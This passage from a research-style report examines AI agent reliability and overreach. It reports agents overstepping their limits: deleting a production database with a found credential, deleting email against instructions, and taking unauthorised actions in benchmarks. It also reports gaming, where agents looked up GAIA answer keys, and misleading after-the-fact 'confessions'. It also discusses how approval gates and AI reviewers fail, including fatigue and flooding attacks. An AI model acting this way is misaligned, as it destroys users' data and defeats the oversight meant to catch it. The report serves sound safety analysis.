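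**Rule violations** fell the most, from nearly two-thirds of airline tasks to about one in twenty. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ by only a run or two, which isn't evidence that the newer model is worse. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's average severity of 0.6 is higher than the value they assign to a medium violation.

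### Whether enough capability would settle the matter

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are responding to the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models improve, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They accept this reasoning for perfect agents.

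If an agent's accuracy is *A*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*A* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. At 99.9% accuracy the minimum is 0.996, so there is little left to measure. At GPT-5.5's 79.5% the minimum is 0.35, and consistency could be almost anything above that. The objection will therefore become stronger for narrow jobs that agents learn to do almost perfectly. But a company still won't know from accuracy alone what happens in the remaining 0.1% of runs, where one agent might stop and report an error while another with identical accuracy might delete a table.

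The study has other limitations. It covers two kinds of task and runs each with only one scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results. Another scaffold might give quite different scores. A language model judged the violations. Running agents at temperature zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the most accurate settings.

Such tests can easily go wrong, and this one needed two corrections. In an earlier version, the formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five, so it made agents look less consistent than they were. Agents could also reach the answers to GAIA, because the file with each question included the correct answer, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answer key. The researchers have fixed the formula, removed the answers from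 the files and blocked the common websites. The tracker's newest model dates from May 2026, and the group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so models released since then may do better.

### Repeated success as a release rule

Agent developers often report pass@*k*, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. This suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the best result. An operator migrating a live database cannot do that, so pass^*k*, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all *k* attempts, is the better measure for unattended work.

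An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but a 59% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). A second agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same accuracy, but scores 90% on both measures. The second agent is much easier to make safe if the company can identify the tasks it fails. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines pass^*k* with reworded tasks and injected tool failures to test whether an agent keeps succeeding under harder conditions.

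Some developers use repeated success to decide when an agent is ready for release. One method published in 2026 specifies three to five trials, and another, called DUCTILE, specifies at least ten. The table shows what passing every trial of one task would mean, using the same calculation as for longer failure-free tests.

| Clean trials of one task | Highest failure rate not excluded at 95% confidence | Chance of passing for an agent that fails one time in ten |
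|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |

These rules can catch an agent that usually fails, and they take little effort to apply. But like the rule of ten clean approvals, they can't justify removing human approval for an action that could destroy data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent out of a sandbox, but they don't propose numbers. They also argue, plausibly, that testing the Replit agent with reworded versions of the order not to delete the database would have revealed its weakness, but they didn't test that agent.

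### Going beyond what the user allowed

An agent can finish its task correctly on every run and still overreach, which means taking an action the user didn't authorise without any attacker prompting it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks.

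Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. One agent published some of the user's sensitive code in a forum post and then reported the correct fix. The benchmark counts that run as both a success and a breach of authorisation.

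The test environment doesn't block the forbidden actions, but the agent never needs them to finish its task. Another language model simulates a user who is available throughout but doesn't watch the agent and replies only when the agent asks something. This user refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes but doesn't otherwise reveal which actions are forbidden.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three scaffolds, and each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once. The agents took a forbidden action in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its worst.

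Not all of these runs count as overreach in the strict sense, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text planted by a third party. But the attacks don't explain the result. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent, agents took forbidden actions less often when there was an attack (17.6% of runs) than when there were only ordinary pressures (23.5%). Ordinary pressures include a vague instruction, an out-of-date setting, or a permitted route that takes more steps than the forbidden one. Developers may have trained these models more to recognise attacks than to stay within the limits of an ordinary request.

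Agents completed the task in 1,209 of the 1,315 runs with a forbidden action, so checking only for task completion would have missed most of these runs. The overall rate of forbidden actions was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), though it fell with more effort for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol took forbidden actions in 13.5% of runs in one scaffold and 18.9% in another. A company therefore can't take a model's result in one scaffold as evidence about an agent built with another.

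Agents took forbidden actions almost as often when the action would cause direct harm, such as losing data or money, as when it wouldn't. In 91 matched pairs, the rates were 17.9% and 20.8% of runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents would be much easier to trust with a critical system if they overstepped their permissions only when doing so was harmless.

### Why asking the user may not explain the difference

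Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They took a forbidden action in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, scaffold, reasoning effort and subject area. If consulting the user caused the difference, requiring it in every run might reduce the 21.6% rate by about a third.

But the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks probably have boundaries that are easier to notice, and an agent that notices a boundary is more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. Adjusting for subject area doesn't remove differences between individual tasks. The simulated user also makes asking look more useful than it might be in an office, where people can be slow to reply, unsure what they want or tired of questions. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone concludes that asking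 caused the improvement.

The timing of the questions further complicates the comparison. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked the user a question and took a forbidden action, it asked only after the first forbidden action, too late to prevent it. Excluding those 214 runs would make asking look far more protective, but that comparison would also be unfair, because an agent that takes a forbidden action on its second step has had little chance to ask. A better experiment would require agents to ask before every risky action in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

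Those 214 runs show the risk of relying on an agent to request approval when it needs it. A control outside the agent has to block the action until a person approves it, whether or not the agent asks.

### The same agents fail on the same tasks

To see how much of this was chance, Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, which gave 720 combinations of agent and task.

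| Result | Rate |
|---|---|
| Single runs in which the agent finished the task within its authorisation | 75.7% |
| Combinations in which it did so all three times | 63.6% |
| Combinations in which it took a forbidden action at least once | 24.3% |

If every run had an independent 75.7% chance of going well, only 43% of the agent-task combinations would have gone well all three times. The actual figure was much higher because bad runs were concentrated in particular combinations. Randomness still mattered, since some agents behaved well on one run but not on the next.

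Agents repeated their overreach even more consistently in a second benchmark. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, for a total of 25,207 runs including some comparisons between scaffolds. For the three models that overreached most, a task that led to overreach at least once did so in about 85% of runs on average. If an agent has an 85% chance of overreaching on a task, it will get through three trials without overreaching only about once in 300 times.

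A handful of trials is therefore often enough for each task, and a developer with runs to spare should spend them on new tasks.

### Which boundaries agents cross

Cao and colleagues call overreach "authorization drift". Each of their tasks has a permitted route that takes some effort and a shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. For example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies a contact record with everything the agent needs. The agent could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the email. Nobody tells it to, but its tool results contain details that make the extra search seem like a natural next step.

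The researchers distinguish four kinds of drift:

- data drift, in which the agent reads information beyond the limits of the task
- tool drift, in which it uses tools that it isn't permitted to use
- scope drift, in which it does more than the user requested
- time drift, in which it carries on or makes new plans after it should have stopped

The table gives results for five of the 13 models. The last four columns show the share of tasks with each kind of drift, and one task can have several kinds.

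| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with any drift | Data | Tool | Scope | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 54% | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 57% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 43% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 26% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

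Data drift, in which an agent reads more than it should, is the most common kind of overreach for every model. It can be a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't by itself damage a database or a plant. The other three kinds are probably closer to the risk in a critical system, because they include agents changing things or continuing to act. They are less common, but still occur in 13–23% of tasks for the three most capable models in the table.

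The kinds of drift also tend to occur at different times. Data drift is most common between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, scope and time drift after about 60%, and tool drift near the end. A company could limit how much an agent may read while it gathers information, and use an ordinary program to end the session once the requested change is in place.

More capable models drifted more in this benchmark, partly because weak models did so little. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overreached, but it finished barely a quarter of its runs. Ministral-3-14B, a mid-sized model, finished without drifting most often, in 63% of runs, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In AuthorizationBench, completion rates did not correlate with forbidden actions across the 24 configurations, but nearly all configurations completed more than 80% of the tasks, so there were no weak agents to compare.

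A low rate of overreach can be misleading on its own. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a scaffold that makes a plan before acting, the share of runs with drift fell from 61% to 8%. But the share of drift-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. An operator who saw only the drift rate might give more authority to an agent that usually failed to complete its task.

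### How far the results carry over to real work

The researchers chose tasks likely to provoke overreach, so none of the overreach rates estimates how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues had two models each attempt every candidate task four times, and kept only the tasks where at least two of the eight runs took a shortcut. They call the benchmark a stress test and say it doesn't measure how common drift is in normal deployments.

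Some tasks may also have been unfair. A person who checked 20 of Cao and colleagues' tasks found that the permitted route was workable in only 14. Impossible tasks may have inflated the rates of overreach. They can't explain most of it, though, because at least one run finished without drift on 86% of the tasks that the researchers analysed.

Other features of the tests could make the rates too low. Both benchmarks detect only forbidden actions listed in advance. An agent that archived a user's messages as requested and then deleted an unrelated folder would get a clean result if that deletion wasn't on the list. AuthorizationBench also limits each run to 35 turns and about five minutes, so it doesn't test jobs that last for days.

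All the accounts, records and services in both benchmarks are artificial. Real workplaces have other people changing the same data, and unwritten permissions, such as an understanding that one colleague may edit another's spreadsheet. These results don't show whether an agent would overreach more or less often there.

Language models judged much of the behaviour too. Cao and colleagues detected drift with fixed rules but used a model to judge whether the agent had finished its task. In AuthorizationBench, a model judged both task completion and whether the agent had taken forbidden actions. A person who checked 100 of its records without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with all 100 judgements about completion and 97 about forbidden actions. In one disagreement, the user had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket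 price range. The person, unlike the model, thought this was too much.

The judge's 3% error rate hardly matters when agents take forbidden actions in 19% of runs, but it would make the judge useless for confirming a rate of one in 1,000. If the judge wrongly flagged even 1% of good runs, false alarms would outnumber real violations by about ten to one, and a person would have to check every flagged run.

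The number of tasks also limits what these tests can show. An agent with a perfect record on all 26 airline tasks could still fail on up to 11% of similar tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a perfect record, that upper bound falls to 1% with AuthorizationBench's 286 tasks and about 0.5% with Cao and colleagues' 648. The 25,207 runs don't lower it further, because they come from 13 different models attempting the same 648 tasks. The invented database agent's rate of one dangerous failure in 4,000 requests is about 18 times lower than the smallest rate that any of these benchmarks could confirm, even for an agent that never made a mistake.

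## Permissions granted in practice and the incidents on record

In those benchmarks, researchers deliberately left the agents able to take the forbidden actions. In real work, what an agent can do depends on the settings its user chose or left at their defaults, and on any passwords and keys it can find. This is easiest to see with coding agents, because their makers document the settings in detail and have published some figures on how people use them.

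### From asking every time to never asking

The table compares three widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, from the company Anysphere.

| Who decides | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, action by action | Manual mode | Allowlist mode with an empty list | Read-only mode |
| The user, in advance | Allow rules | Allowlist mode | Rules for commands with a given beginning |
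| A second AI model | Auto mode | Auto-review | Auto-review |
| Nobody | Bypass mode | Run Everything | Full access |

Many of these products also have a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and network addresses a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex normally edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder without asking, and needs approval, by default from the user, to go further.

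An allow-list can permit much more than its author intended. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written that rule. One user had pre-approved a command that starts a second Codex agent with all checks turned off.

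In 2026, two of the three makers replaced the user with an AI reviewer by default. Cursor stopped offering "Ask Every Time" to new users in May and made Auto-review its recommended default a week later (*Run Modes*). Anthropic followed in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing most files in the project need no review. A second model checks most other actions. By default it blocks database migrations in production (the live system that customers use), mass deletion in cloud storage, and deleting any database the agent didn't create in that session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one of Anthropic's tests, the second model stopped 89% of dangerous commands, and Willison points out that the other 11% would have gone through. Anthropic still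 advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto mode therefore gives an agent unattended authority, with another AI model as the checker. Bypass mode removes the checker too, though a few protections remain. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a prompt that appears when a command would delete the user's home directory or the whole file system. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. The check can miss some commands, and users can turn it off with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions".

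**Inherited credentials** give an agent authority that nobody decided to grant. A coding agent usually runs under its user's own account, so it can use many of the keys stored on the user's computer. Auto mode lets Claude Code read the `.env` file, where developers keep passwords and keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without asking. The service receives the same valid key whether a person or an agent sends it, so it can't distinguish between them.

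OpenAI restricts its own staff's use of Codex more than the product requires. *Running Codex safely* describes a company-wide setting that keeps Codex in a sandbox, and a network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar sites.

### How much freedom users give

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands. By June 2026, 62% of users had avoided prompts by using bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

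People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops).

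Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but few of the interruptions look like emergency stops. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

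The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this estimate isn't directly comparable with turn lengths, and the estimate is for a success rate of only 50%.

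Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%). A model classified the actions from limited context, so it may have missed approvals given elsewhere in a customer's system.

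Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of an AI reviewer using 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The AI reviewer allows 713 of the 720 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer route after four of the rejections, leaving three for a person to decide.

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the company's cloud provider, Railway, later published its own (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on most of what happened.

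The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. Its credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the Railway account. The agent apparently assumed that the volume belonged only to staging. It sent one request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

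A key with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would have prevented this. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made through its website, but a request sent directly by software took effect at once. An approval prompt might have helped less than it seems, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and a reviewer who believed that the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

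The newest usable backup Crane could see was three months old, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data from off-site backups it kept for disasters. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that this took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact, more than a day after the deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software.

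Crane wrote that every Railway key had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project, and concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Later reports added errors. The OECD's incident monitor has an AI-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), that lists "significant data loss" even though it is dated the day after Crane announced the recovery. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's product, and Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates it. Anysphere makes Cursor, and Anthropic made only the model. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

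Much of the coverage quoted a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The language model generated this text afterwards, in reply to an angry question, so it isn't a record of why the agent acted. The request the agent sent and the permissions of the key it used are much firmer evidence.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her posts about what followed. She had asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to, but it started deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

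The likely cause is compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's text limit. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was much larger, and her instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the conversation was shortened. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, those weeks of good behaviour were no evidence about this failure.

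When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes and that it had violated the instruction. If compaction had removed the instruction, the agent could have known about it only from her question. This is another reason not to treat an agent's apology as an explanation of its behavior.

Yue's rule existed only as text in a conversation, while the agent's mailbox access allowed it to delete messages. Read-only access would have prevented deletion no matter how much of the conversation was lost. Anthropic warns that compaction in Claude Code can also remove a limit the user stated in chat, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. Many mail services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so deleted email is often easier to recover than a deleted database.

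### The 48,000 files and the television series

Other widely reported cases rest on much weaker evidence. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the post has since disappeared, so outsiders can't check what permissions the agent had or whether the developer recovered the files.

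The story is technically believable. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and in that mode it can also delete files inside the project without asking. A sandbox wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent still has to change the project it is working on. The best protection is a recent copy of the project somewhere the agent can't write.

The October case may not have involved an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* was one of many articles about the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality series. The claim came from unnamed sources quoted in the newspaper Aftonbladet. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), they said the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server and the agent had wiped the finished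 edit.

*Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports TV4's denial that AI was responsible. TV4 has an interest in denying it, but a named broadcaster's statement is better evidence than unnamed sources, and this should not count as an agent incident without more evidence. On either account, a working backup would have saved the season. Without one, the programme needed a complete re-edit, and its premiere moved from November 2026 to 2027.

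### What the incidents have in common

The agents had more power than their tasks needed. PocketOS's agent had a key to the whole account, and Yue's could delete mail, though its job was to make suggestions. Both agents, like the Replit agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, had written instructions that should have prevented the damage. Instructions affect how likely an agent is to attempt an action, but a key with narrow permissions can block the action even if the agent attempts it.

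The PocketOS agent also mistook production for a test system. A person might make the same mistake when both systems use similar names and accept the same key. If the staging computer holds no key that works in production, the mistake does no harm.

Railway's ordinary backups disappeared along with the volume they were meant to protect. PocketOS recovered because Railway had other copies that its customers, and therefore the agent, couldn't delete.

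The damage usually happened too fast for live supervision to prevent it. Yue noticed in time to intervene, but she could not stop the agent from her phone. The controls that would have worked in these cases are fixed limits that either block a command before it runs, as a key with narrow permissions does, or make it reversible, as Railway's 48-hour delay does.

All these cases concern data, and most of the victims were individuals or small organisations, so they don't show how often agents cause trouble in factories, power stations or the largest cloud services. Anthropic does describe a near miss on a large computing cluster of its own. Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The AI reviewer in auto mode stopped it.

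Some of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample also appear to involve physical work, including moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory and responding to fires, but Anthropic can't tell which were simulations.

### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

Calculating a probability of failure on demand requires the number of dangerous failures and the number of demands. News reports cover some of the failures but almost none of the demands. Two hypothetical agents with ten reported incidents of data loss each could therefore have very different probabilities of failure.

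| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Tasks completed | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Reported incidents per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Share of incidents that users report | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 2,000 |
| Actual incidents per task | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Tasks in which the agent can delete data | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual incidents per such task | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |

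The ten incidents are compatible with several conclusions about which agent is safer. The agents look equally safe from the first row alone, but B looks a thousand times safer once the number of tasks is included. If B's customers are banks that keep their accidents quiet, that advantage shrinks to a factor of ten. If B also spends 99% of its time on reports that can't damage anything, it is ten times more dangerous than A whenever it has the power to delete.

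Nobody knows what share of incidents is reported. A company that restores its data in an hour has little reason to tell anyone, while a small company with a viral complaint has good reason to publish. Crane, for example, wrote partly to get attention while he waited for Railway. Journalists prefer stories about agents that apologise, which may be why Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* puts the apology in its headline.

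Reports can also inflate the count. TechRadar covered the Reddit post again two days later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*), and a careless researcher could count both articles or include the Swedish television series. Cyera, which sells AI security software and so benefits from a large number, advertises 188 cases of damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Even if 188 is accurate, we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many tasks went well.

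AI companies can better measure how often incidents occur because they can also count the uneventful sessions. Anthropic has published part of such a measurement. It had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, 2.4% did.

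Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not accident rates for ordinary use. Assuming the safety systems missed nothing serious, 2.4% would mean about one serious action per 42,000 sessions if they flagged one session in 1,000, or about one per 830 if they flagged one in 20. The comparison between the modes is also uncertain, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

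Incident reports are more useful for finding ways a system can fail than for estimating how often it does. One incident, in which PocketOS lost its database, was enough to show that a key for managing web domains could also delete a database, and any other Railway customer could then check their own keys. To learn how often its agent fails, a company has to keep its own records, including the number of tasks of each kind, the permissions in force, and the bad commands that a reviewer or fixed limit stopped.

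## How well human approval catches errors

A human gate reduces risk only when the reviewer refuses something harmful. If an agent makes a harmful proposal with probability *p* and reviewers catch a fraction *d* of such proposals, the formula for fixed limits, with a miss rate of 1 − *d*, gives

residual risk = *p* × (1 − *d*)

A company can remove the gate without adding risk only if the agent's error rate first falls by the same fraction *d*. The table shows this calculation for the invented database agent, which proposes a dangerous command once in 4,000 demands. The last column uses the rule of three.

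| Share of harmful proposals caught (*d*) | Gate multiplies risk by | Dangerous commands that get through | Fall in the agent's error rate needed to remove the gate | Clean tests needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 in 80,000 | 95% | 240,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 in 13,300 | 70% | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 in 5,000 | 20% | 15,000 |

A company with careless reviewers could therefore drop the gate after a modest improvement in the agent, while one with excellent reviewers would need an agent 20 times better. Few companies know how good their reviewers are. In recent experiments with people supervising agents, *d* was roughly 0.4 to 0.75, but bad proposals were much more common than they should be in real work.

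### Eighteen actions on a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

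One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. The third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Overreach actions blocked | Prompts per person |
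|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 34 | 142 of 238 (60%) | 18.0 |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 44 | 166 of 308 (54%) | 10.0 |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 97 of 245 (40%) | 10.9 |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but also blocked less overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer, although the second difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Every private-information request that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no legitimate requests, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

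Overreach isn't always harmful, and no real money was at stake. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of overreach. People might block an even higher share of damaging actions.

The AI reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three of the eleven necessary ones, and referred them to people, who approved 46% of the overreach. If the system had refused everything the reviewer flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three necessary actions. This is one model's judgement of one scripted day, so it doesn't establish that AI reviewers are better than people, but it shows that a person's decision can undo a reviewer's good one.

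### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect agents to make oversight harder, because the user has to follow a long stream of steps while trying to get a job done.

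In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

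Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. The seven advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the faults, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller.

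### Vigilance when errors are rare

If one correct task is enough to relax a reviewer, thousands of correct tasks could have a much worse effect. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly in visual search, where people look for a weapon in an X-ray image or a letter T among Ls. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more just because targets became rarer. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when half did. Among professionals, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

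Only 0.025% of the database agent's proposals are dangerous, compared with 39% of the actions in Yan's study, so reviewers at work may catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones than Yan's participants did. But reading a command is different from searching a picture, and rarity doesn't always make people miss more. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which it did so only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Someone who approves commands probably gets roughly this kind of feedback, since nearly every approved command turns out to be fine.

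If the effect carries over, *d* falls as the agent improves. Suppose the database agent becomes ten times safer, proposing a dangerous command once in 40,000 demands, and its reviewers relax so that *d* drops from 0.7 to 0.4. The residual risk falls from 1 in 13,300 to 1 in 66,700, a fivefold improvement instead of a tenfold one.

Adding reviewers may not solve this either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements of the same items generally reduced errors, but did not reduce misses in a condition where 10% of items were targets and individuals already missed more than half of them. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of harmful commands, a majority vote misses 65%. Letting any one of them block a command would cut that to 22%, but would also block more good commands.

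### Too many prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

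Asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which bases this argument on a model of reviewer fatigue, not a study of real reviewers. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions a day, ten of them harmful. If a filter sends a reviewer only 50 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, the reviewer has time to read them and catches 90% of the harmful ones, or about seven. If it sends all 500, the reviewer catches only half of the harmful ones, or five. An attacker could exploit this weakness by flooding a reviewer with harmless approval requests, a risk that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes, citing work by Google DeepMind.

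### What helps reviewers catch more

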